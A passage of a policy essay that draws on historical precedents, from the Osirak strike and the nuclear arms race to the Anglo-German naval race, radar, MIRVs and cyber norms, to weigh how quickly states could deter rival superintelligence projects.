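| Israel on Syria, 2007 | Destroyed a reactor that was almost finished | No known attempt to rebuild | No open retaliation |
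| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | Badly damaged the main enrichment sites | Early estimates ran from a few months to two years | Less access for inspectors and another war in 2026 |

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Iraq never rebuilt it, so the strike closed that route to a bomb. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq had no dedicated weapons programme at the time and that the attack provoked it into starting one. Its scientists turned to enriching uranium in secret, which was harder and slower. Even so, Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon when the 1991 Gulf War and later inspections ended the effort. The strike may have delayed an Iraqi bomb by several years or not at all, depending on what Iraq would have done with the reactor.

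The Syrian case went better for the attacker. Israel did not publicly admit the 2007 strike for more than a decade, and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor. This made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. Syria's nuclear programme also depended heavily on one site and on foreign help, whereas a large AI industry has many data centres and thousands of skilled people.

Iran had a much bigger programme and had prepared for an attack by putting one enrichment plant under a mountain. Israel began bombing on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. An early American intelligence assessment put the setback to the programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Inspectors could no longer verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. The war did not settle the dispute,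 and by 1 March 2026, a little over eight months after the ceasefire, Iran was again at war with the United States and Israel.

An AI project could recover from an attack before its facilities are fully restored. Suppose an attack destroys all of a developer's chips, and replacing them takes 12 months at a steady rate. If its researchers keep working on a small number of rented machines and double the efficiency of their software over the same year, the developer would regain its old capability in about eight months, with only two thirds of its chips replaced. The attacker would gain more time if it could also block the supply of new chips. The United States might be able to do this to China, but China would find it much harder to do to the United States.

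A red line with inspections would be more stable, but it would probably take more than two years to build even if both governments cooperated, and an attack would make cooperation much less likely. The 2025 strikes on Iran gained the attackers some time, but Iran then suspended its cooperation with international inspectors, which left the attackers with less information about how much time remained.

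## How long nuclear deterrence took to form

Nuclear weapons provide the best-documented case of rival states building a new form of deterrence. Historians have the stockpile figures, the intelligence estimates and records of many of the debates about whether to attack first, so they can say roughly how long each part took. The American monopoly lasted just over four years. The treaty in which both superpowers agreed to stay vulnerable to each other came 27 years after the first atomic test.

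### From the first test to the 1972 treaty

The United States tested an atomic device in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and dropped two bombs on Japan three weeks later. That September, the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466. Figures from the US Department of Energy put the stockpile at 2 weapons in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948, 170 in 1949, 299 in 1950, 438 in 1951 and 841 in 1952. The stockpile therefore took about four years to reach the minimum and about seven to reach the ideal.

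Even these numbers overstate the strength of the early force. The historian David Alan Rosenberg, who published the first of them in 1982, found that the bombs were stored as separate parts and that 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. In 1948, only about 30 bombers could carry them. In May 1949, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff judged that even if the bombers hit seventy Soviet cities, the Soviet Union would keep fighting.

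The stockpile grew very fast but was still small because it had started from almost nothing. Between 1945 and 1949 it doubled roughly every seven or eight months, about the rate METR first found for AI time horizons.

Hydrogen bombs settled whether a few weapons could do enough damage. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield* records that President Truman decided to pursue one on 31 January 1950. The device the United States tested in November 1952 released about 500 times as much energy as the first atomic bomb. The first Soviet thermonuclear test came only nine months later, and its timing shocked the United States, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

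| Date | Step | What it added to deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| July 1945 | First American test | A means of punishment, in tiny numbers |
| August 1949 | First Soviet test | The beginning of a Soviet means of retaliation |
| November 1952 and August 1953 | American and Soviet thermonuclear tests | Costs larger than almost any gain from war |
| 1954–1957 | Soviet bombers able to reach America, then the first intercontinental missile test | Soviet ability to punish the United States at home |
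| November 1960 | First patrol by an American Polaris missile submarine | American retaliation that a surprise attack could not prevent |
| June 1963 | Agreement on a Washington–Moscow hotline | A way to communicate in a crisis |
| Late 1960s | Hundreds of Soviet missiles in silos, and modern missile submarines | A Soviet second strike |
| May 1972 | Treaty limiting missile defences | A shared understanding that neither side would try to block retaliation |

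### Four dates that are easy to merge

Bernard Brodie, an American strategist, set out the idea of nuclear deterrence in *The Absolute Weapon* in 1946, when the United States had nine atomic bombs and no other country had any. He argued that armed forces had existed to win wars but would now exist mainly to avert them, and that the most urgent task was to guarantee that the United States could retaliate after an atomic attack, a capability known as a secure second strike. Deterrence theory did not become widely accepted until about 1960.

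The United States was able to do grave harm to the Soviet Union by 1950, about five years before the Soviet Union could do the same in return. By June 1950, the United States had almost 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them to Soviet targets. The Soviet Union had perhaps five bombs, according to CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, and could have reached America only by sending bombers on one-way missions or by smuggling weapons into harbours on merchant ships. The same series lists 50 Soviet weapons in 1952 and 200 in 1955. *Arms Control*, an encyclopedia article, says the Soviet Union had aircraft capable of bombing America by 1954.

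Nuclear forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate came even later. American missile submarines began patrols in 1960, and missiles in underground silos followed in 1962. The Soviet Union had only about ten intercontinental missiles in 1961, all of them exposed and slow to prepare for launch. During the Berlin crisis that year, White House aides studied a limited surprise attack that might have destroyed most of the Soviet long-range force. Soviet leaders couldn't be confident that they could retaliate until the second half of the 1960s.

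Accepting mutual vulnerability took longest. In 1961, a secret American committee on the effects of nuclear war estimated that a Soviet surprise attack would kill between 48 and 71 million Americans, according to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs of Nuclear War* (2014). By 1963 the committee was describing a "nuclear stalemate". Its final report that year found that neither country could avoid very severe damage, whoever struck first, according to the Center for Public Integrity. But when American officials proposed limits on missile defence at a summit in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, objected that defending one's own people was moral. The two countries took another five years to reach a treaty.

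Even then, both governments only partly accepted mutual vulnerability, and they kept looking for ways out of it after signing a treaty that recognised it. The American stockpile had grown to 31,255 warheads in 1967 (Federation of American Scientists, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*), far more than retaliation required. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad 1994) describes all American Cold War policy as a continuous search for superiority, and dates the strategy of "assured destruction" to 1964–73.

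### Why having the bomb was not enough

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), which *Foreign Affairs* published in January 1959, the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter argued that deterrence did not follow automatically once both sides had nuclear weapons, though many commentators in the 1950s thought it did. He pointed out that one obsolete bomber arriving first could destroy many modern ones on the ground, so deterrence depended on how many weapons a country would have left after an attack.

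He listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the air defences, and destroy its targets despite any shelters or evacuation. An attacker can study all six and concentrate on the one the force is least able to clear.

Suppose each bomber has an 80% chance of clearing each of the last five hurdles. About 33% (0.8^5) would succeed. If a surprise attack cuts the chance of surviving on the ground to 5%, about 2% (0.05 × 0.8^4) would succeed, and a force of 1,000 bombers would destroy about 20 targets instead of 330.

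Wohlstetter disputed a remark by the journalist Richard Rovere that ten American bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter a Soviet Union with 10,000 nuclear missiles. He put the chance of a bomber surviving an attack by those missiles at about one in a million, even if the ten stood in separate shelters. The odds would be that low even if each missile had only a 1.4% chance of destroying its target. The attacker could fire 1,000 missiles at each bomber, and the chance that all 1,000 would fail is 0.986^1000, or a little under one in a million.

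The American bomber force was also less ready than people believed. Many people thought a third of the strategic bombers were always in the air and ready to fight. Wohlstetter used congressional hearings to show that the average bomber flew 31 hours a month, or about 4% of the time, including flights without bombs.

His reasoning about the second strike has held up better than his forecast. He feared that at some points in the 1960s the United States might be unable to deter an attack because Soviet forces could strike in great strength with little warning. In 1961 the Soviet Union had only about ten intercontinental missiles, too few for such a strike. The Soviet arsenal was the vulnerable one, and that helped produce the most dangerous crisis of the period. In 1962, Nikita Khrushchev sent medium-range missiles to Cuba partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones.

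### How poor the warning was

American analysts had four years to work out when the US nuclear monopoly would end, and their estimates became less accurate over that time. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the estimates through the records of the CIA office responsible. In October 1946, the office expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, it had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest. That month's report to Truman, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, added that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in 1947. The office repeated its dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

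Relying on prewar geological surveys, the analysts thought a shortage of uranium was holding the Soviet project back. They had better evidence from a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, who reported shipments of 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. Calcium is useful for extracting uranium from its ore, and total American production was only three to five tons a year. With that much calcium, the Soviet Union could have been making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts decided that known uranium reserves couldn't support so large a project and kept their estimate.

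They also based their timetable on the American bomb project, although the Soviet Union had stolen many of its secrets and knew from the start that a bomb would work. They gave the question little attention. None of the about 80 estimates the office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to it.

The United States did much better at detecting the test than at predicting it. General Eisenhower assigned the Army Air Forces to build a detection system in September 1947, and an interim version was operating routinely by the spring of 1949, a few months before the test (Burr 2009). On 3 September, a weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. The system had already raised 111 alerts, all with natural causes such as earthquakes. After further flights and laboratory tests, Truman announced on 23 September that an atomic explosion had taken place in the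 Soviet Union. Three days before the announcement, the CIA office had issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

After this surprise, American estimates tended to overstate Soviet capabilities. Air Force intelligence suggested in October 1949 that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States, but Burr says the Soviet Union still had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951. In 1958, the secret committee on nuclear war predicted that a Soviet attack in 1961 would include 234 warheads delivered by missile. After missing one breakthrough, a government may well prepare for several that don't exist, and in this case doing so sped up the arms race.

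### Why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union

The Americans could see that their nuclear monopoly would end, and a rival's expected rise makes preventive attack tempting. Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war became widespread among American planners after 1945. Because it went against a strong national ideal of never striking first, leaders who favoured it often spoke cryptically. In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews openly proposed starting a war to compel peace, and the government immediately disowned the speech. President Eisenhower raised the question of preventive war privately in 1953, but his government formally rejected it the following year.

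Military weakness explains much of the United States' restraint before 1950. *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, from American Foreign Relations, recounts that the US Army had shrunk from more than eight million men to fewer than two million in nine months. If bombing seventy cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, an attack would probably have begun a long war in which Soviet troops overran Western Europe. In Powell's model of a rising rival, if war would destroy a third of what the two sides could have shared, starting one is worthwhile only to prevent the rival's power from jumping by more than 50 percentage points.

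American weakness explains less of the restraint over the next few years. In 1952, the United States had 841 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had about 50. The United States could have done enormous damage at much less risk to its own cities than it would face ten years later. But it was already fighting in Korea, its allies in Europe would have suffered first, and nobody had a plan for governing a conquered Soviet Union. Leaders also seem to have sincerely objected on moral grounds, since they kept returning to the objection in private.

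The bad estimates of how long the nuclear monopoly would last may also have helped. A president who expected it to last until 1953 felt less pressure to exploit it in 1948. Accurate intelligence would have led to an earlier decision, but probably the same one, because there were so few bombs.

### The debate over China's bomb

Mao Zedong authorised a full nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified records to show how seriously the United States considered stopping the programme. President Kennedy mused aloud about sending an anonymous aircraft to destroy the Chinese facilities. His officials drew up contingency plans for air attacks and discussed a commando raid with the government of Taiwan.

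In April 1964, Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, produced the first detailed analysis of the benefits and drawbacks of attacking China's nuclear plants. He examined four methods. An American air raid would need too many sorties, Taiwan could not carry out a raid of its own, and the United States had no suitable agents inside China. A sabotage team of 100 men dropped from Taiwan might badly damage one plant, but several plants would probably have to be hit at almost the same time. Johnson estimated that a successful attack would delay China's programme by perhaps four or five years, after which China was likely to have rebuilt underground. In the meantime, it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

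Johnson also questioned whether the danger justified the risk. He expected China to use a small arsenal cautiously, for prestige and to deter attacks on its own territory. George Rathjens, an arms control official, thought this too complacent, arguing that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than a similar loss would hurt China. Mao's later conduct supported Johnson's forecast, because China did not use its bomb to cover an attack on its neighbours.

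On 15 September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided to let the Chinese nuclear test go ahead rather than attack without provocation, and he agreed. They left open the possibility of joint action with the Soviet Union, but when the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, raised the subject ten days later, the Soviet ambassador replied that a Chinese bomb had no importance for either country. A presidential election was also only weeks away.

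An attack could easily have missed the source of the bomb's fuel. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, but it used uranium enriched at Lanzhou. Johnson's study described the Lanzhou plant as incomplete, although it had produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January. A raid on the supposed plutonium reactor at Baotou would have left the plant untouched. In August the CIA said that the test would not come until after the end of the year, and on 15 October, the day before China exploded the bomb, it said that the test would come within six to eight months.

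The new arsenal's deterrent effect is harder to establish. An October 1963 State Department study, published by the National Security Archive, accepted that a bomb would have "direct military value" to China as a deterrent against attack on its territory. During border fighting in 1969, the Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear facilities. China had a few dozen weapons at most, none protected on submarines, and would have had little warning of an attack. Its leaders were frightened enough to leave Beijing that October. The Soviet Union did not strike, perhaps because it couldn't be sure of destroying every weapon, but it also faced the prospect of a long land war and American disapproval. The episode is consistent with a small, vulnerable arsenal being able to deter an attack, but doesn't prove that it can.

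### Two readings of the record

From the first American nuclear test, it took about 15 years to build a secure American second strike, more than 20 to build a Soviet one, and 27 to reach a treaty recognising the result. This history can be read pessimistically, because if a deterrent against AI took anything like that long, it would arrive well after the dates most forecasts give for superintelligence.

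The other reading is that states didn't need the finished system. The American nuclear monopoly brought surprisingly little power, even though it should have given a decisive strategic advantage if any lead in military technology could. Communists took control of Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, though it had no atomic bomb. Truman seems to have felt that the weapon wasn't making an impression. According to CrimeReads, he said after hearing about the 1948 tests that if Stalin could only see such an explosion, there would be no question of another war.

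The Soviet Union had a crude deterrent before it had the bomb, because its army could threaten Western Europe. A handful of bombs then made it more confident. Burr reports that the 1949 test emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's plan to invade the South. This counts against calling early deterrence a success. It may have protected the Soviet Union from American attack, but it also encouraged a war that killed more than two million people.

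On balance, the second reading explains why the superpowers avoided a nuclear war in the first ten years, and the first explains why they came close to one in 1962. The Soviet Union did fail to establish deterrence in time. The American threat matured around 1950, about five years before the Soviet Union could seriously retaliate and at least fifteen before it could be confident of doing so after a first strike. It survived this gap because of its army, American reluctance, and the difficulty of winning the war that would have followed. A state that relied on crude deterrence against AI would need similar protection in the meantime.

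### How far the comparison with AI goes

The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says that experts and officials regularly compare the arrival of superintelligence with that of the atomic bomb, and asks how appropriate the comparison is. It is quite close for intelligence work. Analysts in the 1940s measured uranium, the input they understood best, and dismissed evidence that didn't fit. Today, a better algorithm could similarly mislead an agency that counts chips. The comparison is also useful for physical weapons, since a laboratory breakthrough can precede a usable force by years.

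The nuclear precedent fits software much less well. The United States took five years to go from 2 bombs to 299, whereas a company with one capable model can run thousands of copies as soon as it has the chips. An atomic bomb also did not help its makers design the next one, whereas AI might do so in an intelligence recursion. An aircraft could collect airborne evidence of the Soviet test five days later, but a laboratory can automate its research without leaving such evidence.

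Several states already have a second-strike capability that AI would have to overcome, an advantage no state had in 1945. According to an article in Lawfare, it is far from obvious that AGI could destroy that capability. If AI leads to an ordinary threat of conquest, much of the work that took 27 years is already done.

MAIM aims to prevent a rival from developing a capability, whereas nuclear deterrence between the great powers formed after both sides had the weapons and discouraged their use. The closer precedents are the American debates about stopping the Soviet and Chinese bombs. In both cases the United States, the stronger country, considered an attack, could not be confident of the result, and learned to live with a nuclear-armed rival. That was tolerable because the bomb gave the Soviet Union and China the power to retaliate but not to dominate. A government that expected superintelligence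 to let a rival dominate might not make the same choice.

Some steps could go faster this time. Governments already understand second strikes and red lines, so they would not need to spend a decade working out the theory. Hardware can also be built quickly when leaders are alarmed. The US Navy had its first Polaris submarine on patrol about four years after the programme began, helped by an acceleration after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957. But a programme of the same length starting in December 2026 would finish at the end of 2030, three years after the AI Futures Project expects AI to have overtaken the best human researchers. Faster engineering also would not have shortened the five years between Kosygin's objection and the treaty, which were spent on persuasion and bargaining.

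## What other strategic developments show about timing

Nuclear deterrence is a single, unusual case. States also had to respond to a growing threat when Germany built a battle fleet before the First World War, when bombers improved in the 1930s, when missiles began to carry several warheads, and when governments took up hacking. The table compares these four cases.

| Case | Growth of the threat | When the threatened state recognised it | Response and time taken | Did it deter? |
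|---|---|---|---|---|
| German battle fleet | From a third of British strength in 1900 towards a planned two thirds by 1920 | Between about 1901 and 1908; historians disagree | More and better British ships, mostly from 1909 to 1914 | Neither fleet prevented war |
| Bombers | A German air force of almost nothing in 1933 and roughly 4,000 aircraft in 1939 | Mid-1930s, after earlier alarms | A radar network in four and a half years | No, but the defence worked in 1940 |
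| Missiles with several warheads | Three warheads per American missile from 1970 | Before the first flight tests | Soviet copies by the mid-1970s and a first agreed limit in 1974 | No nuclear war, but no restraint in building |
| Cyber operations | 14 times as many reported incidents at US agencies in ten years | Between 2007 and 2015 | Commands, attribution and norms over about two decades | Perhaps the gravest attacks, but not the rest |

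### Tirpitz and the danger zone

In 1898, Germany began building a battle fleet to deter Britain, which had the strongest navy in the world. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the programme, wanted a "risk fleet" that Britain could defeat only at an unacceptable cost. According to *The Race with No Finish Line* (Skold, 2023), Tirpitz's minimum was two German capital ships, the largest class of warship, for every three British ones in the North Sea. Britain would then hesitate to blockade German ports and might make concessions over colonies.

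Until the German fleet was ready, it would be big enough to alarm Britain but too weak to fight it. Tirpitz called this period the "danger zone" and expected it to end by 1905. In the meantime, he wanted German diplomats to conciliate Britain and stay out of colonial quarrels. Many Germans feared that the Royal Navy would destroy their ships in harbour without warning, as it had done to the Danes at Copenhagen in 1807. In February 1905, a junior minister at the British Admiralty said publicly that the navy could strike before the other side had read in the papers that war had begun. Britain never attacked, but shortly before the First World War, Tirpitz still thought Germany was in the danger zone and expected it to end in 1915.

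The date when the German fleet would be strong enough to deter Britain kept moving because Britain was building too. In a draft memo of February 1900, *The "Risk Fleet"*, Tirpitz's Imperial Naval Office calculated that a new law would raise the German fleet from a third to two thirds of British strength. It assumed that Britain could not expand as fast, because it had many old ships to replace and trouble finding crews. According to Seligmann's *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage?* (2016), Tirpitz thought 60 German battleships would force Britain to have at least 90, more than it could pay for.

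A small formula shows how much depended on that assumption. Let G and B be the number of German and British ships at the start, and g and b the number each country adds per year after replacing old ones. Germany reaches two thirds of British strength after

t = (⅔B − G) / (g − ⅔b) years.

Suppose Germany starts with 15 ships and Britain with 45, and Germany adds three a year. If Britain adds none, Germany's fleet reaches two-thirds the size of Britain's in five years. If Britain also adds three a year, this takes 15 years. If Britain adds four and a half a year, Germany's fleet never reaches two-thirds the size of Britain's.

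Britain proved able to pay for the naval race. After Germany raised its building rate to four large ships a year in 1908, public alarm in Britain led to a huge construction programme, and the government introduced new taxes. Britain also raised the standard for battleships with HMS *Dreadnought*, launched in 1906, which outclassed every earlier battleship. The designs that followed were bigger and better armed still. Seligmann argues that Tirpitz had planned for a race in numbers but also faced one in quality and cost. According to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), Britain entered the war with 45 dreadnought battleships and battle cruisers built or under construction, and Germany with 26.

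Germany had 58% of the British total, so four more ships would have given it Tirpitz's ratio, but probably not a deterrent. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy* explains that Britain had settled its old disputes with France and Russia, partly because of the German fleet, and coordinated its naval plans with France from 1912. Britain could therefore keep its best ships in the North Sea. It could also blockade Germany from beyond the range at which coal-fired German battleships could operate for long.

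In *England and the German Fleet* (1920), from his memoirs, Tirpitz claimed that the risk of war with Britain had fallen every year as his fleet grew. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and Britain still declared war on Germany in August 1914. British naval superiority didn't prevent the war either. The crisis began in the Balkans, and Germany's war plan relied on its army.

### Radar and the bomber

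Britain had air defences long before it had radar. It organised them after German raids on London in 1917, and by the end of the war they included 16 fighter squadrons, 480 guns and 706 searchlights under central control. Interest in air defence then rose and fell with the perceived danger. The Strategy Bridge's *Innovation Determinants of the World’s First Integrated Air Defense System* describes an alarm about French bombers in 1921, a new air defence command in 1925, and a loss of urgency after the Locarno treaty later that year. Concern fully revived only when Hitler began to rearm Germany.

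The main weakness was a lack of warning. A bomber flying at 200 miles an hour covers 100 miles in 30 minutes. If fighter pilots need 15 minutes to receive orders, take off and climb, then detecting the bomber 100 miles away leaves 15 minutes to spare. Detecting it 20 miles away gives them only six minutes, so they arrive too late.

Robert Watson-Watt, a government scientist, proposed detecting aircraft by radio in a memo of 12 February 1935. Two weeks later, he tested the idea with a BBC transmitter and a bomber on a set course, as UKSSDC's *1935* recounts. Britain had three radar stations by 1937, according to the Bawdsey Radar Trust (2024). Warfare History Network counts five in August 1938 and 21 in September 1939, so 16 of the 21 opened in the last 13 months before the war. If the Munich crisis of September 1938 had led to fighting, Britain would have had less than a quarter of the stations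 it had a year later.

Britain's air defence system took 22 years to develop, counting from the raids of 1917. Radar itself went from demonstration to working network in four and a half years, but it was useful only because Britain also had control rooms, telephone lines, observers and fighters. In *The Air Defence of Great Britain*, Jordan attributes the victory of 1940 to continuous development between the wars.

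Britain's radar system didn't deter Germany from starting the war. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September 1939, and Britain declared war two days later. Radar in southern England could not protect Poland. Britain also kept the system's abilities secret, which made sense for fighting a war but meant that German leaders could not take them into account. The crew of a German airship looked for radar signals along the British coast in 1939 but did not recognise them. Deterrence had already failed by 1940, when the system did what its builders wanted and stopped the German air force from winning control of the sky.

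### Several warheads on one missile

In the 1960s, American engineers developed missiles that could send several warheads, called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), to different targets. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*, the United States flight-tested them in 1968 and deployed a three-warhead missile in 1970. The Soviet Union followed and had far surpassed the United States by the early 1980s.

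MIRVs made a first strike more attractive. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires all its missiles destroys 500 of the other side's and has none left. With three warheads per missile, it can attack all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. Missile submarines still made a first strike too risky for either superpower, but MIRVs gave each more reason to fear that the other might launch one.

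American officials saw the problem before the first test of a missile with multiple warheads. One argued for postponing full tests. A postponement would not have delayed deployment, and it would have left a ban possible. Testing was the easiest stage to monitor, because the missile flew thousands of miles and released its warheads where foreign ships and radars could watch. After deployment, a missile with three warheads might look much like a missile with one, and only an inspector who looked inside could be sure.

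Michael Krepon (Arms Control Wonk, 2016) says the United States could have monitored a ban on further tests of MIRVs, missile warheads that can be aimed separately, without inspections on Soviet territory. He says an official advisory committee told President Nixon this, and he thinks the government mainly wanted to keep its freedom of action. Opponents of a ban argued that it was already too late. The Stimson Center reports their claim that the Soviet Union might have tested MIRVs on its SS-9 missile. The SS-9 actually carried three warheads that could not be aimed separately.

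The arms agreements of May 1972 did not limit MIRVs. The two leaders first agreed on a limit at Vladivostok in November 1974, four years after the first deployment. According to Atomic Archive, they set it at 1,320 MIRV launchers for each country, which was more than either had at the time. Kienenger calls the American policy a "MIRV mistake" in *Diverting the Arms Race*.

Potter (1977) calls it a myth that testing had ended the chance of a verifiable ban on MIRVs, and later treaties partly support him. The 1979 SALT II agreement, which never formally took effect, would have counted every missile of a type tested with MIRVs as carrying them. The 1991 START treaty allowed inspectors to check warheads on site. Verification was still possible, though it had become more intrusive. Persuading governments to give up weapons they already possessed was at least as hard as verification. A 1993 treaty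 to remove MIRVs from land-based missiles never took effect.

### Cyber operations before 2025

Joseph Nye notes in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* that the US director of national intelligence did not list hostile cyber activity among the major threats to the country in 2007, but that it came first by 2015. *Cybersecurity's next phase* (Denning, 2017) reports that incidents at US federal agencies rose by 1,300% between 2005 and 2015, or about 30% a year on average. Some of the increase probably came from better detection and reporting.

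Governments responded to cyber threats mostly by creating institutions and rules. US Cyber Command started work in 2010. Russia put information security on the United Nations agenda in 1998, but a UN group of experts did not agree on voluntary norms until 2015. One norm was that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime.

Attribution of cyberattacks improved unevenly. The United States took less than a month to blame North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. After the NotPetya malware did billions of dollars of damage in June 2017, the American and British governments took almost eight months to blame Russia publicly. The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* explains that American doctrine by then allowed any kind of response proportional to the damage, from public blame to sanctions or military strikes.

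No state is known to have used a cyberattack before 2025 to kill large numbers of people or to disable another country for long, but less serious attacks continued. Hackers cut power to roughly 230,000 Ukrainian customers for a few hours in December 2015, and Russia interfered in the 2016 American election. The Strategist explains that the law treats a cyber operation as an armed attack only if its consequences are comparable to those of a conventional attack, so states find it harder to deter anything milder. The AI-assisted break-ins of 2026 continued this pattern.

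Deterrence is only one possible reason for the restraint. A devastating cyberattack may have been too difficult to carry out, or spying may have been more useful than destruction. Deterrence may also not be the right model. Richard Harknett, who debates Nye in *Is Deterrence Possible in Cyberspace?* (Harknett and Nye 2017), has argued that states are in constant contact online and have to contest each other's operations continuously. Cyber Command adopted a similar approach in 2018. If Harknett is right, the United States spent years trying to build a deterrent before deciding that it also needed another approach.

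### How much four cases can prove

These cases are a biased sample for judging timing. People remember the naval race because a world war followed, radar because it was ready only just in time, and MIRVs because many of those involved regretted them. Threats that governments answered early and quietly may not have been written about.

The distortion can be large. Suppose governments faced 100 serious threats and answered 70 of them in time. If historians wrote about 7 of those successes and 24 of the 30 failures, 77% of the responses they covered would have come too late, compared with 30% of all responses.

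Even without this bias, four cases would be too few to establish a general rule. Suppose all four responses had come too late and the cases were a random sample. If the true share of late responses were only 47%, all four would still be late about 5% of the time. The cases also overlap. MIRVs were part of the nuclear competition, and cyber strategists borrowed many ideas from nuclear deterrence.

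Historians disagree about the dates. Seligmann says British naval intelligence was assessing the German danger from the start of the century. Dirk Bönker writes in 1914-1918-online that other concerns, such as France and Russia, drove British naval policy until well after 1906. If the big naval programme of 1909 counts as Britain's response, it took about eight years on Seligmann's account and one or two on Bönker's. Bönker also thinks it misleading to call the Anglo-German naval race the prototype of modern arms races, yet strategists have used it as a lesson about the Cold War and, more recently, about China's navy.

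### Secrecy, ownership and a faster defender

Germany published its naval building plans as laws, and a battleship took two or three years to build in a shipyard that foreign attachés could watch. Even so, Britain suspected in 1909 that Germany was secretly building faster than it had announced. Other countries could also observe MIRV tests. AI research may produce no such visible sign, so the best moment to agree on a limit could pass without other governments noticing.

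Ownership is another difference. Private shipyards built many of the battleships, but governments ordered them and decided how to use them. AI companies decide for themselves when to train a model and, in most cases, when to release it. The cyber case is the closest parallel, because private companies owned most of the networks under attack and much of the evidence. In 2013 a security firm, Mandiant, publicly identified a Chinese military hacking unit. Private ownership lets a company fix its own systems without waiting for a treaty, but it also makes it harder for a government to promise a rival that a line of research will stop.

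AI may also speed up the defender. A capable model can search for software flaws, sort satellite images or help write an inspection system. The naval formula shows how this could affect a race. If AI made both countries build ten times as fast, the race that took 15 years would take 18 months, and the race that Germany could never win would still be unwinnable. The results would be the same, but any negotiations would have to finish sooner. If only Germany built ten times as fast and Britain still added four and a half ships a year, Germany would reach its target in less than seven months.

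### Which lessons carry over

The lengths of these periods do not carry over to AI, because the four and a half years for radar and the 17 for cyber norms depended on the technology, the politics and the chosen starting date. The cases also give no reliable rule for whether a rival will attack during the danger zone. Britain left the half-built German fleet alone, and the United States did not attack the Soviet or Chinese nuclear programmes, but Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. The MIRV case offers some support for agreeing on limits before testing. The naval talks show that early attempts at limits can also fail, in that case because neither country would accept an agreement that left it worse off.

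The evidence that earlier preparation matters is much stronger. Britain could outbuild Germany because it already had the shipyards, and it could use radar quickly because it already had a system for directing fighters. The Soviet Union copied MIRVs within a few years because it already had a large missile industry. In AI, the equivalents would be intelligence services, secure networks and working contacts between governments, all of which a state can improve before it knows exactly which threat will mature.

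Tirpitz compared his future fleet with a British fleet that he wrongly expected to grow slowly. A state that plans to sabotage AI projects in 2029 would make much the same mistake if it did not expect its rival to have more data centres by then, and to guard them better.

Finally, a state can build its defences without deterring anyone. Britain won the naval race and had its radar network ready, but war still broke out both times. To deter an attack, a defence has to protect what the rival wants to take, and the rival has to know the defence exists. This is difficult with AI because a government that reveals how it would detect or stop a secret project also helps its rival hide the next one.

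## Ways to gain time or to need deterrence less

A state that isn't on track to finish building a deterrent before a threat matures may be able to slow the threat, speed up its own preparations, lengthen a rival's breakout time, or reduce the harm it would suffer if deterrence failed. Each proposal in the table does at least one of these. The times are rough estimates, not published figures, and are counted from the decision to start.

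| Proposal | Effect on timing | First useful effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red line on chips and computing power | Lengthens breakout time | 1–2 years | Delays useful AI along with dangerous AI |
| Resilience | Reduces the harm from an attack, and so the reason to attack | Months for spare capacity, years for the rest | Expensive, and doesn't stop a rival's project |
| Promises of restraint | Give a rival less reason to attack | Weeks to announce, years to become believable | Loss of freedom to act |
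| Mutual slowdown | Slows the threat | Months if companies volunteer, years with inspections | A country that cheats could take the lead |
| Talks and an incident channel | Speed up preparations | Months | Diplomatic effort, with little gain unless limits follow |

### Drawing the line around chips

In his MIRI essay, Abecassis would rather draw red lines at chip manufacture or computing power than at fully autonomous AI research. A rival would have to change very little to cross the line at autonomous research, because AI agents that write commercial software could also look for a way to disable a nuclear arsenal. With the earlier lines, states would deter the development of advanced AI altogether instead of trying to supervise it.

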